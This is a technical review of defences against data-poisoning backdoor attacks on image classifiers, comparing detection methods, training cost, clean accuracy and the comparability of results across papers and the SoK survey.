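Another theorem limits the false positive rate to $\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which is 6.0% for $\alpha=0.05$ and $n=100$. The measured rates were often higher, up to 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. One likely reason is that the model has trained on the images RPP inspects but not on the 100 clean ones. Its predictions should be more stable on images it has trained on, so more of them fall below the threshold. Even if the limit held, RPP would flag about 5% of a completely clean dataset.

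### Wrong labels on untouched images

Some attackers change only labels. In the FLIP attack, 1,500 wrong labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images make a network misclassify 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, although no training image contains the trigger. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, used this attack to test whether detectors fail because of their statistics or because of the features they use.

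Dey and Islam ran the same detection test on features from different networks. The test counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For dogs relabelled mostly as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. It reached 0.995 with features from a network of the same design as the poisoned one, but trained on the correct labels. The poisoned network's features are therefore poor evidence, because that network has already learned to fit the wrong labels.

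Their best test compares each image with the average features of every class and scores how much better another class fits than the labelled one. It needs only the public model, not a clean reference set. The table shows how many images each method must remove to catch 90% of the 1,500 wrong labels.

| Method | Truck to deer: removed | Of these, clean | Dog to cat: removed | Of these, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
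| Spectral signatures | 12,500 | 11,145 | 90% not reached | – |
| Activation clustering | 10,000 | 8,630 | 25,001 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 8,555 | 90% not reached | – |
| Class averages, DINOv2 | 1,419 | 69 | 3,432 | 2,082 |

For trucks and deer, the false positive rate at this point is 17.6% for SPECTRE and 0.14% for the comparison with class averages. After retraining with the cut-offs that Dey and Islam chose for deployment, ASR was 0.97% for SPECTRE and 0.20% for class averages. For dogs and cats, it was 51.3% and 24.3% respectively. A clean model already classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so most of the 24.3% is due to the attack. Many dogs look enough like cats for the wrong label to seem plausible.

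DINOv2 doesn't improve every detector. Within the "cat" class, activation clustering's AUROC fell from 0.903 with the poisoned network's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's. Activation clustering looks for the separate group that a backdoor creates, rather than comparing an image with its label, and a model that never learned the backdoor has no such group.

Dey and Islam tested only CIFAR-10, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 classifies CIFAR-10 images well, with a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 96.3%, but it may help much less with medical scans. When an attacker who knew the test chose which labels to change, the comparison with class averages found only 1.4% of the changed labels. Dey and Islam always deleted suspected samples. Relabelling would be a natural alternative, because the images are intact and a correct label would restore the original sample.

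### What a 99% detection rate leaves behind

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the number of poisoned samples. If a detector finds 99% of the 5,000 poisoned samples in the running example, 50 remain, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. The detector would have to find more than 99.8% to leave fewer than ten. If the attacker had poisoned 500 samples, a 99% rate would leave only five.

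A backdoor doesn't always survive when a detector misses fifty poisoned samples. In Tran and colleagues' worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained and ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, though the attack was weak even with all 250. PGRL missed about 175 of 2,500 poisoned samples under the Freq attack and kept ASR below 2%, probably because its training also suppresses the effect of samples the detector misses.

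A detector with a higher AUROC can leave the attack more successful after retraining. Dey and Islam compared their class-average test with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, on images of dogs and cats, and removed 2,728 images with each. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC (0.959 against 0.951), but ASR after retraining was 67.3%, against 25.7% with the class-average test. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but removal affects only the top-ranked images, and Confident Learning had found fewer of the wrong labels there.

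How a defence treats the samples it flags also matters. In Guo and colleagues' tests, V&B flagged all of Freq's poisoned samples but still failed. This is because V&B returns flagged samples to training without their labels, and clean-label poison can work through the images alone. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a defence by the retrained model rather than by the defence's detection score.

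## Coupling, cost and accuracy compared

To choose a method, a defender needs to know the attack success rate after using it, what it changes in the model, how long it takes, and how much accuracy the model loses if the data turn out to be clean. The table compares what ten of the methods change in the model. "Ordinary network" means the architecture the defender started with, run in the usual way.

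| Method | Added to the primary model | Training of the primary model | What remains at deployment | Clean data needed | Suspect samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Nothing | Loss changes twice | Ordinary network | None | Unlearned |
| E2ABL | Second head | Three-part loss, data re-sorted every epoch | Ordinary network | None | Some relabelled, the rest kept from the main head |
| TR | Shortcut branch | Four extra losses | Ordinary network | None | Not identified |
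| Trap and Replace | Temporary second head | Extra redrawing task, then new final layers | Ordinary network | 1% to 5% | Not identified |
| HARVEY | Nothing | Ordinary, on the sorted data | Ordinary network | None | Dropped |
| DBD | Nothing | Three stages | Ordinary network | None | Labels removed |
| V&B | Nothing | Two phases, with help from a second model | Ordinary network | None | Labels replaced by pseudo-labels |
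| CSC | One extra output | Ordinary, then a retrained final layer | Network with an extra class | None | Moved to the extra class |
| NAB | Nothing | Ordinary, on the edited data | Network with both backdoors, a stamp on every input | None, or 5% for one labeller | Stamped and relabelled |
| PDB | Nothing | Extra loss on marked copies | Network with both backdoors, a trigger on every input, shifted outputs | 10% | Not identified |

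### Coupling during training and in use

Architectural coupling can affect training, use or both. E2ABL and TR add to the network during training, but the defender then removes the addition and deploys the original design. NAB leaves the network alone, but every input needs a stamp when the model is in use. HARVEY avoids both kinds of coupling, because its extra models only sort the data.

Coupling during training is temporary, and for E2ABL it also adds little overhead. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* reports that the second head increases the network's parameters by 20% and its run time by 25%. The larger drawback is that the added component has to suit the network. E2ABL lost five points of clean accuracy when its head was one stage too deep, and TR lost its protection against WaNet and Dynamic when its branch was one block too large or too small.

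Trap and Replace shows how badly a method can transfer to a different kind of network. The November 2025 survey *SoK* includes new experiments with the method on CIFAR-100. Its ASR averaged about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. (The survey abbreviates Trap and Replace to "TR", but this is not the shortcut-branch method of the same name.)

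The connection between the added component and the network also matters. A second head shares early layers with the main model, and those layers stay in place after the head is removed, whereas TR's branch shares only the final classifier. Zhu and colleagues compared TR with the honeypot of Tang and colleagues, which sits on a network's lower layers, using each to protect a clean, pretrained VGG-16 network during fine-tuning on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With a white square as the trigger, ASR was 8.81% for the honeypot and 0.01% for TR. With a black line, it was 10.81% for the honeypot and 0.14% for TR. Clean accuracy was almost the same.

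Zhu and colleagues suggest that what the shared layers learn about the trigger still influences the main model's answers. But the honeypot and TR also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. When Jiang and colleagues compared E2ABL with a version that used a separate model, sharing was slightly better.

A company that fine-tunes a closed model through an online service controls only the data it uploads and the inputs it later sends, so it can't attach a head or a branch, or change the loss as ABL does. It could still sort the data with a separate model, as HARVEY does, or edit the data and stamp the inputs, as NAB does. *SoK* mentions that customers in this situation can't inspect the resulting model. Yet of the 183 defence papers it covers, nearly 60% propose methods for finished models and 33% change the training, while fewer than 5% clean the data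 beforehand or combine stages.

### Training time

Two papers timed several defences on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues used a WideResNet-16-1 network on one RTX 3090 graphics card, and Zhao and Wressnegger published times for HARVEY and four other methods. The table also gives each time as a multiple of the ordinary training time in the same paper.

| Defence | Seconds, TR paper | Multiple | Hours, HARVEY paper | Multiple |
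|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,052 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| ABL | – | – | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| TR | 1,332 | 1.3 | – | – |
| HARVEY | – | – | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| CBD | 2,159 | 2.1 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| D-ST | – | – | 1.76 | 3.4 |
| PDB | 3,360 | 3.2 | – | – |
| ESTI | 5,309 | 5.0 | – | – |
| V&B | 7,750 | 7.4 | – | – |
| ASD | 8,858 | 8.4 | – | – |
| DBD | 13,691 | 13.0 | 19.25 | 37.0 |

TR is quick because it trains one network once, with a small branch beside it. The slower methods in Zhu and colleagues' table sort the data repeatedly or train several networks in turn. Zhao and Wressnegger call HARVEY's run time comparable to that of ordinary training, but it takes 1.8 times as long. The ratio was the same on the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, where HARVEY took 5.68 hours, ordinary training took 3.19 and DBD took 114.

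Even the multiples of ordinary training time differ between the two papers. DBD takes 13 times as long as ordinary training in Zhu and colleagues' paper and 37 times as long in the HARVEY paper, while CBD takes 2.1 and 1.2 times as long. The length of the baseline may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues trained their undefended models for 200 epochs, while HARVEY's final training lasts 100. If the ordinary runs used for timing had these same lengths, a fixed extra stage would add twice as much to the multiple in the HARVEY paper. That can't explain the difference for CBD, whose multiple is lower there. PDB's cost is also uncertain, since Wei and colleagues measured about twice the ordinary time.

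Only Wei and colleagues have measured NAB's training time. They found that it takes four times as long as ordinary training, including the time spent on a self-supervised network. A defender who already has a detector and a labeller would need much less time. NAB's optional filter also adds computation after training.

These differences matter more on large datasets. In *SoK*'s experiments, PDB and AIBD did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K, and some runs of other methods failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Several defences also took longer on clean data than on poisoned data, so defenders who don't know whether their data are poisoned need to allow for the longer running time.

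### Reusing a cleaned dataset

Many developers train more than one model on the same data. HARVEY produces a list of images to keep, which the defender can give to anyone who trains a new model. TR produces no such list, so every new model needs its own branch and defended training run.

E2ABL falls between the two. The defender could save the final split and the new labels before removing the second head, but the split always sets aside a fifth of the data, no matter how little of it is poisoned. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether another network could train safely on the saved data.

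HARVEY's sorting takes about 0.43 hours on CIFAR-10, or 0.8 times an ordinary training run, but later models can reuse the result and need only ordinary training. TR adds about 0.27 of an ordinary run to every model. By a rough calculation, the total added time is about equal after three models, and HARVEY's is lower from the fourth onwards. The two figures come from different papers, so the crossover could easily be at two models or six.

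Sorting mistakes also affect every model later trained on a reused dataset, because the dataset still contains the missed poison and lacks the clean images that were discarded. Under WaNet, HARVEY missed about 25 of 5,000 poisoned images when it sorted with WideResNet-16-1 and about 73 with ResNet-18. The smaller network also discarded about 5,000 clean images, twice as many as the larger one. Zhao and Wressnegger didn't test a final model with a different architecture from the one that sorted the data, so it remains open whether a dataset that is safe for one network is safe for another.

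The effect of missed images depends on the attack. In *TARE* (2026), a study of how much defences reduce accuracy, ten poisoned Blend images (0.02% of the training set) raised ASR from 2.6% to 13.4%, while ten BadNets images had almost no effect. Yet HARVEY missed about 26 Blend images with WideResNet-16-1 and still had an ASR of only 0.99%. The images it misses are those that its reference model failed to learn, so they may also be the least useful for planting a backdoor.

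NAB's edited dataset can also be reused, but only with the instruction to stamp every input. Anyone who trained on it without that instruction would get a backdoored model and not know to stamp its inputs.

### Accuracy on unpoisoned data

Most datasets probably contain no backdoor, so the drawback most users would face is the accuracy a defence loses on clean data. Zhu and colleagues trained models on unpoisoned data with TR and their ten comparison methods, using WideResNet-16-1 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for GTSRB.

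| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.19% | 99.33% |
| TR | 90.37% | 98.90% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 87.34% | 97.01% |
| Fine-pruning | 86.44% | 94.94% |
| ASD | 85.96% | 96.12% |
| PIPD | 85.92% | 93.88% |
| CBD | 84.51% | 75.45% |
| V&B | 84.37% | 98.05% |
| PDB | 82.60% | 92.91% |
| ESTI | 82.22% | 97.87% |
| ABL | 70.35% | 83.90% |
| DBD | 70.10% | 91.16% |

TR lost less than a point on each dataset. ABL, DBD, ASD, V&B and ESTI lost more because, according to Zhu and colleagues, they always treat some samples as poisoned, even when none are.

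This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the size of ABL's drop in accuracy. ABL lost 20.8 points here, compared with 0.7 in the original paper on the same kind of network and 1.3 in the E2ABL paper. It isolates only 500 images, or 1% of the total. If those came mainly from two easy classes and the network forgot both, accuracy would fall by about 20 points, but Zhu and colleagues don't break down ABL's results by class.

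Under BadNets, ABL reaches 86.11% accuracy and DBD 86.94%, both about 16 points higher than on clean data. Poisoning a dataset should not improve a defended model that much. For ABL, the likely reason is that the BadNets scores come from the 2021 paper by Li and colleagues, while the clean-data figure does not. DBD's 70.10% on clean data is close to Zhao and Wressnegger's results on the same type of network, where its accuracy was between 64% and 71% under every attack.

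Other papers report much smaller losses for their own methods. E2ABL lost nothing on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, and HARVEY lost at most 1.3 points. The NAB paper's main text reports no result for completely unpoisoned data.

*TARE* shows that a defence's accuracy under attack, which nearly every paper reports, is an unreliable guide to the accuracy loss it causes in a model that has seen almost no poison. It compares each defence's effect on a backdoored model with its effect on a twin of that kind. For the Blend attack, excluding ABL, the loss on the twin was between 43% and 138% of the reported loss, and it was larger than reported for three of five defences.

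### One baseline, many scores

The E2ABL, NAB, HARVEY and TR papers have only one baseline in common, ABL. If experiments were comparable across papers, ABL's results would be similar in each. The table gives its scores against Blend on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate.

| Paper | Network | ABL's ASR | ABL's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL (2021) | WideResNet-16-1 | 16.23% | 84.06% |
| TR | WideResNet-16-1 | 16.23% | 85.34% |
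| HARVEY | WideResNet-16-1 | 10.27% | 78.30% |
| NAB | ResNet-18 | 1.62% | 89.87% |
| HARVEY | ResNet-18 | 6.59% | 87.66% |
| TR | ResNet-18 | 7.04% | 90.17% |
| E2ABL | ResNet-34 | 16.85% | 84.93% |
| NAB | ResNet-50 | 1.41% | 88.11% |

The network explains only part of the variation. ResNet-34 is between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in size, but the E2ABL paper reports an ASR for ABL on ResNet-34 about ten times higher than the NAB paper reports on either of the other two. For the comparison in the NAB paper, Liu and colleagues had added a fine-tuning stage to ABL. Zhao and Wressnegger also adjusted the method, as their appendix describes. They tried six values of the threshold $\gamma$ and kept the one that gave the best defence, which a real defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

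These differences make it misleading to rank methods by scores from separate papers. Against Blend, E2ABL's ASR is 8.95%, about thirty times NAB's 0.29%, but much of that gap may come from the set-up, because ABL's ASR was ten times lower in NAB's experiments than in E2ABL's. Compared with ABL in the same paper, E2ABL's ASR is about half as high and NAB's is about a fifth as high. Even that comparison is weak, because NAB's ASR is below the rate of ordinary errors.

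The results differ more for other attacks. On ResNet-18, ABL's ASR against Dynamic is 1.74% in the NAB paper, 6.32% in the HARVEY paper and 94.21% in the TR paper. Zhu and colleagues' version of Dynamic includes cover samples, which probably explains the 94.21%. Against WaNet, the figures in the same three papers are 9.11%, 55.81% and 19.93%. The same attack name can therefore refer to different tests.

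A defence's results can also vary widely within one paper. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, PDB's average clean accuracy was 81.70% on ResNet-18 but 91.16% on the closely related PreActResNet-18, close to Wei and colleagues' own result. Such a small change in architecture should not change accuracy by nearly ten points, so the settings for ResNet-18 may have been unsuitable.

No published study appears to compare E2ABL, NAB and TR. None of the three papers uses either of the other two methods as a baseline, and *SoK* tests ABL, PDB and Trap and Replace, but not E2ABL, NAB or TR. So there is no direct evidence on whether a second head, a shortcut branch or an edited dataset protects a model best.

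### What 183 papers report

*SoK* examined papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025 and found that such gaps are common. Only about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, and about 5% report execution time. Most don't discuss what happens when the defence runs on a clean model. Over 73% of defences are tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, against about 20% on ImageNet-1K. (The survey's conclusion says that 73% use "only" the two small datasets, a stronger claim than the one in its introduction.) By the survey's count, more than half the papers don't even report clean accuracy.

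Comparisons also rely on old methods. The newest of the five most common baselines is ABL, from 2021, and the most common attacks are BadNets and Blend. Beating the usual baselines therefore doesn't show how a new defence compares with other recent ones.

The survey's own experiments comprise 2,798 successful runs and took more than 170 days of computing time. They cover three datasets, four networks and five attacks, with each defence at its default settings. The table gives CIFAR-100 averages for methods discussed in earlier sections. Without a defence, the four networks average 79.9% accuracy on unpoisoned data.

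| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | ASR, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 55.0% | 79.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 53.3% | 17.9% |
| CBD | 44.1% | 46.4% | 13.2% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.8% | 17.4% |

These results are far worse than those in the original papers. AIBD had kept about 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but here its accuracy is barely better than guessing among 100 classes. ABL's accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 is 79.9%, the same as with no defence, which suggests that its unlearning step had no effect in those runs. At a 20% poisoning rate, its accuracy drops to 17.9%.

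On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept both high accuracy (about 71%) and a low ASR (at most 1.4% on average). It picks out a clean subset of the data before training. This result is encouraging for methods that work on the data, but Metasift reached only about 12% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet-1K result may be due more to the settings than to the approach.

*SoK* reports ten runs of one BadNets experiment for each defence, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but ASR varied greatly between runs for more than half the defences. Small differences between two methods in a single run, such as the fractions of a point that separate many ASRs below 2%, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

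The survey acknowledges that default settings probably make several defences look worse than they are. Careful tuning would help, but a defender would have to do it without knowing the attack success rate. Zhao and Wressnegger chose ABL's threshold by its results against known attacks, so their scores roughly show ABL's performance at the best of six settings. The default scores are closer to what a defender would get on an unfamiliar dataset with an unknown trigger.
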